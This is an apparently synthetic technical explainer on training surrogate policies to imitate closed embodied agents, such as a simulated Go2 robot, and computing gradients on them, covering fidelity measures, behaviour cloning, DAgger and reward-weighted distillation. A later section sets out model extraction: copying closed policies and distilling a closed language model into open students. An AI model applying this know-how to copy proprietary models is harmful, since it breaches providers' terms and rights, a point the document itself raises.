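# Explaining a closed embodied agent through surrogate policies trained to imitate it

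## What a surrogate policy is and why its gradients are wanted

An embodied agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts in them, such as a robot, a vehicle, or a character in a simulated world. Many embodied agents now run on neural networks, and the companies that train these networks often keep the weights (the numbers that fix how a network turns inputs into outputs) private. Outsiders can watch such a closed agent act but cannot inspect its network to see why it acts as it does. One way around this is to train a second system, called a surrogate policy, to imitate the closed agent, and then study the surrogate. Anyone who has the surrogate can compute how strongly each input drives each of its actions, which outsiders are not allowed to do with the original. It is much harder to establish whether the results also hold for the original.

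### A walking robot as the example

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) simulated a Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. They described its situation with 57 numbers covering the motion of the body, the direction of gravity, the joints, the previous action, the feet's contact with the ground, the commanded speed and timing. Fifty times a second, the controller reads its sensors and returns 12 numbers, one target for each joint. The input numbers are called an observation, the output numbers are called an action, and the rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, usually written $\pi$.

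When an agent lacks full visibility, its observations give it only partial information about the state it is in (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the Go2 has no reading for a wet patch two metres ahead. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions, so a 20-second walk is a trajectory of 1,000 time steps.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a controller, also needs a reward: a score for each step, say one point whenever the robot keeps to its commanded speed. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as the highest expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

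$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that the Go2 earns two seconds from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Two controllers can earn the same return with quite different gaits, so a high return does not show that one is a good copy of the other.

### How much of an agent an outsider can reach

An outsider with the least access has only recordings, which are logs of observations and actions from whatever situations the agent happened to meet. Queries are better because the outsider chooses the input. For example, they can give the controller two observations that differ only in whether the body is tilted or level, then compare the joint targets. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains agents in small discrete worlds this way, by searching for the smallest change to a situation that alters the chosen action.

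Some agents also reveal action probabilities. When an agent chooses from a list, these show how close it is to switching. A policy that favours left over right by 51 to 49 is much closer to switching than one that favours it by 99 to 1, which the choice alone does not show. Probabilities would add less for the Go2, whose actions are already continuous numbers. Developers of closed language models differ in whether they reveal probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) includes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model, for which log-probabilities were available, but leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which expose none. The fullest form of access is to all the weights, and an outsider needs it to compute exact derivatives of the agent itself.

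Robot policies that the public cannot open are easy to find in 2026. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a vision-language-action model, which takes text, camera images and the robot's joint readings and returns robot actions as numbers. Google DeepMind distributes the model only to "Trusted Testers". In an announcement the same day, the company put its reasoning model for robots on a public platform but kept the action models for early-access partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model. It runs on cloud servers and has gone to partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, but not to the public, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

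Whether an agent is closed therefore depends on what access a person has to it. On its *Gemini Robotics On-Device* page for the 2025 version, Google DeepMind invited trusted testers to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own data. These testers can do more than query the model, but they may not be able to read the weights they change through the developer's tools.

### Gradients, saliency and integrated gradients

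A gradient with respect to an input is a rate of change. Suppose that raising the Go2's tilt reading by 0.01, with everything else fixed, raises the target for one hip joint by 0.008. The derivative of that target with respect to tilt is then about 0.8. The gradient is the full list of such derivatives, one per input, and with 57 inputs and 12 outputs there are 684 of them at every instant. (Training uses gradients too, but those are taken with respect to the weights.)

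Anyone who can query the Go2's controller could estimate all 684 derivatives with 58 queries by changing each input slightly in turn, so the case for a surrogate is fairly weak for a small controller like this. The case is stronger for agents that use cameras. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, each of which would need its own query, and an agent that navigates by sight may draw on many images for one decision. A neural network whose weights are available gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Where there are only recordings, nobody can change the inputs and observe the result, so fitting a model of some kind is the only way to get a derivative.

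Turning a gradient into an explanation takes a choice of what to differentiate. The action may be a dozen numbers, so the analyst first picks a single score $F(x)$, such as one joint's target or the log-probability of the chosen move. Plain gradient saliency then scores input $i$ by

$$S_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

*STAR* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a robot-manipulation policy while it runs, reduces an action made up of many numbers to a single number $F$. It holds the direction of the chosen action fixed and takes $F$ to be the action's length along that direction. The saliency map then shows which parts of the image support the action the policy selected.

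Saliency has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that its derivatives depend on the inputs' units, so a derivative per radian can't be compared with a derivative per newton. A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the input's value. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) used this product to compare the influence of camera images, words and previous actions in household-robot policies.

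The second weakness is saturation. Imagine a hip correction equal to twice the tilt but capped at 0.3, and a robot tilted by 0.5. The correction sits at its cap, a slightly larger tilt changes nothing, and the saliency of tilt is zero, although tilt is the only reason there is a correction. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

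$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a level robot as the baseline in the example, the derivative is 2 for the first 30% of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is therefore 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.6 gives an attribution of 0.3, which equals the correction that tilt produced. In general, for well-behaved functions, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the baseline. A level robot and a robot lying on its side are both possible baselines for the Go2, and they give different attributions because each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

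### What gradients have shown on open agents

The Go2 study shows how useful the agent's own gradients can be. Ziegler and colleagues corrupted the robot's sensors in 37 ways and tried to identify the faulty sensor each time. They succeeded in 8 cases when they ranked sensors by how far their readings strayed from normal for that point in the stride. That rose to 33 when they weighted the squared deviation by the squared gradient of the policy, so that a strange reading counted only if the policy responded to it. However, this second method requires access to the policy's weights.

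Most recent gradient work on embodied agents concerns vision-language navigation, in which an agent receives a written instruction and camera images and moves step by step through a building. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, examined four open models. At 200 decision points, they marked by hand the image regions that mattered for the next move and checked how much of each attribution map's strongest area fell inside those regions. For the top 1% of pixels, integrated gradients scored 0.42 to 0.52, depending on the model. A method that blurs parts of the input and measures how the planned path changes scored 0.48 to 0.66.

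Those figures are less impressive than they look. Under integrated gradients, at least 37% of the top half of the pixels still lay inside the marks, so the marks must cover at least 18% of the average image. A random map would therefore score at least 0.18, and perhaps much more. A low score is also ambiguous, because agreement with human marks cannot show whether the model relies on the wrong regions or the method misidentifies the regions it relies on. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models respond about equally to regions a person would call irrelevant, but they also suspect that gradients fade over the long path from the action back to the pixels, which would make the maps diffuse whatever the model relied on.

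In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) added a test that does not depend on human opinion. They hid the highlighted regions, measured how far the log-probability of the chosen action fell, and subtracted the average fall from hiding random regions. Their own method differentiates the chosen action's score with respect to the model's attention weights, then favours evidence from the current stage of the instruction. With one navigation model, it scored 31.98 on one benchmark, against 17.66 for Grad-CAM, an older gradient method. On a second benchmark the two were nearly level, at 28.46 and 27.83. They also found that existing methods produce much the same map at different stages of a route. An agent told to pass a pool table and stop at a television should be using different evidence by the end, so a map that hardly changes probably leaves that evidence out.

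Even a sound attribution covers only one decision, and it may be only weakly related to behaviour over a whole route. When Makowski and colleagues blurred the images stored in memory, CorrectNav's individual decisions changed more than AwareVLN's, but AwareVLN's success rate fell further. With 90% of the memory blurred, it dropped from 58% to 16%, while CorrectNav's dropped from 56% to 36%.

### Two types of surrogate

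All of these studies examined agents whose weights were available. For a closed agent, the derivatives have to come from a surrogate, a word used for two rather different things. One kind, the gradient-accessible surrogate, is usually another neural network trained on the agent's recorded actions (behaviour cloning) and sometimes also on reward. It can be about as opaque as the original, but it is useful because researchers can run saliency methods and integrated gradients on it.

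A readable surrogate is simple enough for a person to inspect directly. The literature on explaining reinforcement learning mostly uses "surrogate" in this sense, and 17 of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières tabulates fit decision trees. A tree for the Go2 might branch on whether the tilt exceeds some threshold and then on which feet touch the ground. Such a tree is of little use for gradients because its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Simplicity also limits how closely a surrogate can imitate the original policy. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) considers, as one case, finding the linear policy most similar to an expert, and acknowledges that a policy from such a restricted class may never match the expert's performance.

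The two types overlap, since a linear policy is readable and its coefficients are its gradient. The surrogate that Ziegler and colleagues fitted to the Go2's controller is similar. It adds a correction for each joint to a repeating gait, and each correction, before its size is capped, is a sum of separate contributions from the inputs. This form suits walking in a steady rhythm. An equivalent for a policy that folds laundry from camera images is harder to imagine, and a neural network seems the likelier choice there.

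### Three kinds of fidelity

Milani and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. For a surrogate policy, we need to distinguish between kinds of fidelity, because a copy can be good in one respect and poor in another.

Action fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's action matches the agent's on the same input. If a navigation agent and its surrogate choose the same move on 940 of 1,000 observations, action fidelity is 94%. If the agent went forward on 900 of those observations, that is only four points better than a surrogate that always goes forward. For continuous actions, a common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the agent's actions that the surrogate reproduces. The Go2 surrogate reached an $R^2$ of about 0.98 on fault-free walks.

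Closed-loop fidelity is how closely whole trajectories match when the surrogate itself is in control. Suppose the Go2 walks straight at 0.5 metres per second for 20 seconds, and a surrogate does the same except that small errors in its joint targets make it turn at 0.01 radians per second. Both cover 10 metres, but the surrogate ends about a metre off to one side, where it could hit a wall.

Attribution fidelity is how closely the inputs that drive the surrogate's actions match those that drive the agent's. When a four-legged robot trots, diagonally opposite legs move together, so the front-left and rear-right knee readings can be almost identical. Suppose the agent sets a joint target to 0.8 times the first reading plus 0.1 times the second, while the surrogate has learned 0.1 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Whenever the readings are equal, both models output 0.9 times that reading,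 and action fidelity is perfect. But their gradients, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), put the larger weight on different legs, and their cosine similarity is only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. Chlenski and colleagues measure this kind of agreement without gradients, by deleting pieces of the input and correlating the changes in the two models' outputs, so the measure can be used on a closed target.

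An explanation computed on a surrogate is therefore at first only a hypothesis about the agent. Milani and colleagues note that a readable surrogate gives an explanation of "the approximated model, not the original policy", and the same is true of neural surrogates. No published study appears to have taken a closed embodied agent through the whole procedure and then compared the surrogate's gradients with the agent's own. An outsider who can query the agent can still test the hypothesis by intervention, which means deliberately changing one input. If raising the front-left knee reading by 0.1 while keeping the other reading fixed moves the surrogate's target by 0.01 but the agent's by 0.08, the surrogate's account of that joint is wrong. An outsider with only recordings of ordinary trotting could not detect this error.

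## Collecting the agent's behaviour and fitting a surrogate to it

The most direct way to build a surrogate policy is behaviour cloning, which needs only recordings of the closed agent's observations and actions. These are easy to collect if the agent is easy to run. An hour of walking gives 180,000 observation-action pairs for the Go2. But the pairs cover only situations the agent encountered, and a surrogate that takes control soon encounters situations they don't cover.

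### The steps of behaviour cloning

The analyst first chooses the surrogate's inputs. Ideally these are the agent's own inputs in the same form, because the surrogate has gradients only for the inputs it receives. If the agent works from raw camera images and the surrogate from a list of detected objects, the gradients may show that the distance to a chair matters, but they can't show which pixels the agent used to find the chair. Extra inputs are also a problem, because the surrogate may come to rely on information the agent never had, such as the robot's exact position in a simulator.

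The next step is to record whole episodes of the agent's behaviour under varied conditions. The recordings should include failures, since the aim is to explain what the agent does and not just what it does well.

The choice of architecture depends partly on the task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies (linear rules, decision trees and neural networks) to imitate neural-network experts. The policies almost always matched the expert's reward on classic control problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Neural networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari games, though only about 400 of the policies were for Atari. An analyst who wants gradients will normally pick a neural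 network, even where a tree would earn more reward.

After fitting the surrogate, the analyst must test it on whole episodes held out from training. At 50 readings a second, neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so a random split of steps would fill the test set with near-copies of the training data. The same dependence limits how much the surrogate can learn from long recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the standard guarantee on cloning error improves with more trajectories but not with longer ones. The analyst also tests closed-loop fidelity by putting the surrogate in control.

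### What the training loss compares

For an agent that picks from a list of actions, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which *CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for teaching robots interactively, writes for a batch of $B$ pairs as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \hat\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the surrogate with weights $\theta$. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if the surrogate gives the agent's action a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if that probability is 0.99.

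For continuous actions, a common choice is the squared difference between the two actions. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, used the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors and so gives outliers less weight. For a difference $d$ between the surrogate's action and the agent's, it is

$$\ell(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{if } |d| < 1,\\ |d| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

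Squared error is known to work poorly when the agent does different things in the same situation. If a robot swerves left around a post half the time and right the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which steers the robot into the post. A surrogate that outputs a distribution over actions avoids this.

Where the agent reveals its action probabilities, the surrogate can match them all, for example by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's policy $\pi^*$ and its own:

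$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

When only the chosen action is visible, repeated queries can recover the agent's action probabilities only if it draws its actions at random from them. This takes many queries. After 100 queries on one observation, the estimate of a 50% probability still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the agent always takes its top choice, every repeat gives the same answer.

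A surrogate fitted only to an agent's choices can have gradients of the wrong size. Suppose an agent's log-odds of turning left over right are $2x_1 + x_2$, and it turns left whenever they are positive. A surrogate with log-odds of $20x_1 + 10x_2$ makes exactly the same choices. Its gradient points in the right direction and ranks the two inputs correctly, but it is ten times too large, so it overstates the agent's sensitivity to both. Training with negative log-likelihood favours the larger gradient, because the loss keeps falling as the surrogate assigns higher probability to the agent's choices.

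### Memory and missing sensors

Standard behaviour cloning assumes that the current observation is enough to determine the action, but many agents also act on what they remember. A household robot facing the kitchen door, for example, may go in or turn away depending on whether it has already looked inside. To imitate such an agent, the surrogate needs a history, supplied either as a fixed window of recent observations and actions or through a network with its own memory. An analyst who can query the agent can check for memory by showing it the same final observation after two different histories and comparing its actions. However, longer histories also contain more misleading correlations that the surrogate can learn.

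A missing sensor is worse, because more data doesn't help. Suppose a delivery robot brakes with a force of $0.2v + 0.5u$, where $v$ is how near an obstacle looks on camera and $u$ is how near it seems to an ultrasound sensor that the recordings leave out. On ordinary routes, $u$ averages $0.8v$. The best prediction of the force from the camera alone is then $(0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8)v = 0.6v$. A surrogate that learns this may predict the braking well, but its gradient is three times the camera's true influence of $0.2$.

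Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something outside the data affects both what the recordings show and what the agent does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, devotes a chapter to imitation from confounded recordings when the learner has access to neither the environment nor the expert. Querying the agent makes the problem simpler, because varying the camera reading while the ultrasound stays fixed would give the correct 0.2.

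### Why a cloned policy drifts

A surrogate trained by cloning learns from states the agent visited. Once in control, it makes a small error, reaches a slightly unfamiliar state, and is more likely to make another error there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get, which goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let an episode last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the surrogate picks a different action from the agent with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the agent visits, then

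$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square has a simple origin. An episode contains about $T\epsilon$ errors, and each one can spoil up to $T$ steps.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound on the extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. This is also the maximum possible over 100 steps, so a surrogate that agrees with the agent 99% of the time could in principle fail completely. The expected loss is smaller in a more concrete worst case, where the first error ruins that step and every later one. It is then the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ for $t$ from 1 to 100, or about 37 steps. That is still more than a third of the 100 steps, which last only two seconds on the Go2.

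### Querying the agent where the surrogate goes

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the agent's answers on the states the surrogate reaches. In its simplest form, it runs as follows:

1. The agent acts for some episodes, and the surrogate trains on the recordings.
2. The surrogate takes control. At each state it reaches, the agent supplies the action it would have taken there.
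3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the surrogate trains again on the whole set.
4. The second and third steps repeat, and the analyst keeps the version that does best in validation.

For the Go2, this means running the surrogate in a simulator or on a second robot, sending its sensor readings to the closed controller, and recording the controller's 12 joint targets without carrying them out. If the agent has a memory, it needs the surrogate's whole history up to that point. A software agent can label states in the background while the surrogate stays in control, but human experts find this sort of labelling awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control keeps switching between a person and a policy, the system oscillates and the person struggles to give useful corrections.

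If the surrogate's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over right afterwards. The recoverability condition is that $u$ stays small, as it does when a wheeled robot turns a little too far and can steer back, but not when a drone clips a wall and can't recover. In the example, the extra cost is at most 1 when $u = 1$ and at most 5 when $u = 5$. If an error can never be undone, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 100.

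The two bounds use different error rates, so DAgger's advantage depends on whether it gets the second rate as low as cloning gets the first. The guarantee of such a low rate assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, and it compares the result only with the best policy the surrogate's architecture can express. Still, when Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on classic control and simulated robots, DAgger trained their students more efficiently than cloning.

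Repeated rounds of queries can be expensive. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses a single round to train web agents from a closed teacher that answers only in text. Its analysis has to account for errors that text can contain but a plain action label can't, such as a fluent reference to something the student never saw on the page. These errors don't arise with a closed controller that returns joint targets.

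### What later work changed

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound still holds for a given $\epsilon$. Foster and colleagues instead studied how much error remains after training on $n$ recorded episodes with the log-likelihood loss, and they analysed whole episodes rather than single steps. Suppose a deterministic surrogate departs from a deterministic agent somewhere in 1% of episodes, rather than on 1% of steps. In the other 99% of episodes their trajectories are identical, so the extra cost over 100 steps is at most $0.01 \times 100 = 1$.

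For deterministic agents, they prove that the extra cost is of order

$$T\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the surrogate could represent. This grows linearly with $T$ without a single query to the agent. The proof requires that one of those policies is the agent's own and that the same network serves every time step. Under these conditions, interactive querying can't improve on cloning in general. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed: the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. If the agent acts at random, quadratic growth can return.

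These conditions are hard to meet for a robot like the Go2. Its joint targets are continuous, so a surrogate will almost never reproduce all 12 exactly, and an $\epsilon$ that counts any mismatch as an error is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' results on a walking robot show that continuous control need not behave this way. An analyst who doesn't know the robot's dynamics can't tell in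 advance which result applies, which is a good reason to test the surrogate in control of the robot.

Robot builders often reduce drift by having the policy predict a chunk of several actions and carry them out before taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which an ordinary policy's error grows like $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks of $k$ actions limit the growth to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Ignoring constants, the error over 20 steps grows by a factor of 121 with chunks of 10, compared with about a million without chunking. A policy that acts on old observations gets the same benefit.

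Both techniques make a surrogate harder to use for explanation. If a surrogate acts on the observation from ten steps ago, its output has zero gradient with respect to every current reading, even if the agent reacts to current readings instantly. Every action after the first in a chunk has the same problem. Chunking may therefore improve closed-loop fidelity but make attributions worse.

A surrogate may also drift because the agent remembers something the surrogate doesn't. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) trained policies to imitate scripted experts with and without memory, and varied how many actions a policy carried out before looking again. Steps to reduce compounding error, including three rounds of a DAgger variant, changed the best number of actions only modestly. Whether the expert had memory mattered more. Compounding error played a large part only with the smallest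 dataset, of 100 demonstrations. If a surrogate drifts, it is therefore worth checking for a difference in memory before collecting thousands of corrections.

The theory of Foster and colleagues also assumes that the surrogate can represent the agent, which is doubtful when a small network copies a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* They trained experts with two hidden layers of 64 units on four standard control tasks, then fitted students with layers of 2 to 64 units. Cloning and DAgger both performed well at 64 units and got worse as the student shrank.

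Their own method, OVI, performed much better. It queries the expert on the student's states, as DAgger does, but learns how good each action is instead of which action the expert picks. They prove that this works whenever the student can represent the expert's value function (the expected return after each action), which can be far simpler than its policy. They also prove that a simple value function is not enough without queries.

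OVI is poorly suited to explaining an agent, however. In a synthetic test, it quickly matched the expert's return, but its trajectories stayed the same distance from the expert's, while DAgger's moved closer. Viano and colleagues say it may be wasteful to learn how an expert breaks ties or responds to features that don't affect the return, but an explainer may care most about those responses. If the Go2 changes its gait whenever the floor is red and walks just as well, OVI need not reproduce the change, and its gradients would not show that colour matters.

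Interaction also helps when the agent's answers are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that querying the agent on states the learner itself reaches is then the better method. Foster and colleagues' analysis does not cover this case, because it assumes clean feedback.

### When the agent can't be queried

An outsider who can't query the agent may still be able to disturb it. The established method DART adds noise to the expert's commands during recording, so that the data include the expert's recoveries. The recordings should store the action the expert intended, not the noisy one. Pushing the Go2 or laying an uneven floor could have a similar effect. Policy-Calibrated DAgger develops an offline way to set the amount of noise.

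An analyst who has only recordings must hope that the agent already moved through a wide range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. A vehicle log with gusts, detours and sudden stops is therefore more useful than a longer log of driving down an empty road. Where the log has few examples, the surrogate's actions and gradients are extrapolations, and the analyst should restrict explanations to situations near the recorded ones.

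### Copying a policy as a security problem

Security researchers call the same construction model extraction. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) consider someone who can run a closed policy and see which actions it chooses, but not its action probabilities or weights. They call a copy successful if its expected total reward is within $\delta$ of the original's and the expected distance between the two action distributions is at most $\xi$. They prove that an imitation-learning algorithm produces such a copy if its error on actions is at most $\xi$, the steps on which the policies differ account for less than $\delta$ of reward, and extraction and imitation search the same set of policies.

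The proof is short because the two problems have nearly the same definition. It means that results on imitation, including those on drift, also apply to copies of closed agents. Chen and colleagues used an adversarial form of imitation and report copies that reached 100% of the original's performance and 97% behavioural fidelity. The definition covers only rewards and actions, so a copy can meet it without responding to the same inputs as the original.

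Zhuang and colleagues gave the copier even less information. It can query the policy but has no access to the environment and doesn't know the valid range of the inputs. A camera pixel normally lies between 0 and 255, but an unlabelled sensor reading could have any scale. The copier therefore has to estimate which inputs the agent normally receives before imitation can work. Zhuang and colleagues also found that policies were easier to imitate on inputs unlike those they normally receive, so a surrogate could score well on random numbers but still imitate a robot poorly when it walks. Most explainers know which robot they are studying and so have more information than this copier, but tests on arbitrary inputs could mislead them too.

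Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) caution in *CoT-Proxy* that providers' terms of service may restrict the use of a model's outputs to train other models, and that anyone who copies a closed model should check them. Copying a model in order to explain it does not by itself exempt anyone from those terms.

### How far students fell short of a closed teacher

Kopiczko and colleagues also recently measured how much performance a smaller copy can lose. The closed teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model whose reasoning is hidden, and the students were open models with about 4 and 32 billion weights. The agents worked in software, so the results apply to robots only indirectly. In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday apps on a user's behalf, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported faults in code. The students trained either on the teacher's actions alone or on its actions plus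 the short reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface returns. The table gives the share of test tasks solved.

| Model | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and summaries | 48.2% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, actions only | 44.4% | 27.8% |
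| Qwen3-32B, actions and summaries | 59.1% | 35.2% |

The students learned a great deal from actions alone, but the larger one solved only half as many AppWorld tasks as the teacher and under a third as many SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench figures for trained students come from single runs. Part of the gap is due to testing on tasks outside the 90 AppWorld and 500 coding tasks used for training, rather than to poor copying. The students also worked differently from the teacher. On SWE-bench, the teacher averaged 16.8 responses per task, while the larger student with summaries averaged 38.5.

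The students' written reasoning suggests that a model trained only on a teacher's actions can keep its own way of reaching a decision. Kopiczko and colleagues examined the first two turns of each task in a parallel AppWorld experiment with an open teacher. The teacher never began its reasoning with "Okay", but the 4-billion-parameter student did every time before training and still did after training on the teacher's actions.

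Two of the study's choices would be mistakes when building a surrogate to explain an agent. For the coding tasks, Kopiczko and colleagues kept only the 2,970 of 4,000 teacher trajectories that succeeded. This makes sense for training a capable student, but it discards the evidence of how the teacher fails. They also scored students by success, which would penalise a student for faithfully reproducing one of the teacher's mistakes.

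## Adding reward to the imitation objective

Behaviour cloning penalises a harmless mismatch between the surrogate and the agent as heavily as one that makes the robot fall. Many methods for copying policies therefore add a reward to the training objective. It may be a task reward, which scores how well the surrogate does the task, or an imitation reward, which scores how closely it behaves like the agent. The choice matters for explanation because a task reward trains the surrogate to do better than the agent, and wherever it does better, it no longer copies the agent's behaviour.

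Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, write many of these methods as a single update. Training moves the surrogate's weights $\theta$ against the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \big(-\hat R_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \hat\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta \ell_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the surrogate's disagreement with the agent at step $t$, $\hat R_t$ is the total reward from that step onwards, and $q$ is whichever policy is in control during data collection. The first term makes an action more likely if high reward followed it. The second makes the surrogate's choices more like the agent's. There are four main ways to combine imitation and reward:

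- A weighted sum uses both terms at once, with task reward in $\hat R_t$.
- Cloning followed by reinforcement learning starts with the imitation term and then switches to task reward.
- Advantage-weighted imitation replaces task reward with the agent's advantage function, which gives how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same state.
- Reinforcement learning on an imitation reward drops $\ell_t$ and puts a score for resemblance into $\hat R_t$. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is the best-known example.

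### One state with two actions

Consider a single state in which the agent goes left with probability 0.9. The task gives a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so the agent usually makes a mistake here. Let $p$ be the surrogate's probability of going left, and suppose the analyst minimises

$$L(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p) + \beta p.$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy between agent and surrogate, which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The last term penalizes missing the reward, with weight $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta p^2 - (1+\beta)p + 0.9 = 0$, whose smaller root is the solution. The table also shows what happens if the task rewards going left instead.

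| $\beta$ | $p$ if the task rewards right | $p$ if the task rewards left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

When the task rewards going right, the surrogate's preference switches from left to right at $\beta = 1.6$. At $\beta = 2$, an analyst studying why the agent goes left is using a model that goes right more often than left. The surrogate's average reward, $1-p$, has risen from 0.10 to 0.59, so anyone choosing between surrogates by average reward would pick this one over a faithful copy.

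The last column shows a milder distortion. The agent already prefers the better action, left, and the surrogate keeps that preference at every $\beta$. But the probability of going right falls from 10% in the agent to 3% in the surrogate at $\beta = 2$, so the surrogate favors left more strongly than the agent does.

Adding reward also changes attributions. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.9 when a warning light is on and 0.1 when it is off, while the task always rewards going right. A surrogate trained with $\beta = 2$ goes left with probability 0.41 when the light is on and 0.03 when it is off. The light shifts the surrogate's probability by 0.38, compared with 0.80 for the agent, so the surrogate understates the light's influence by more than half. In log-odds, the light's effect falls from 4.4 to 3.0, a smaller but still large distortion.

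### Weighted sums in practice

Methods that use such sums grew out of policy distillation, which originally involved no reward. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained student networks to imitate DQN agents, which estimate the value of each action (the future reward they can expect from it) and take the action with the highest value. The KL divergence from the target probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(q^T/\tau)$ worked best as the loss. Softmax turns the teacher's action values $q^T$ into probabilities, and a lower temperature $\tau$ makes the targets favour the top action more strongly. At $\tau = 0.01$, the value the team chose, two actions whose values differ by 0.01 get targets of 73% and 27%, and a difference of 0.05 gives 99.3% and 0.7%. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) still uses this loss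 to shrink policies for mobile networks.

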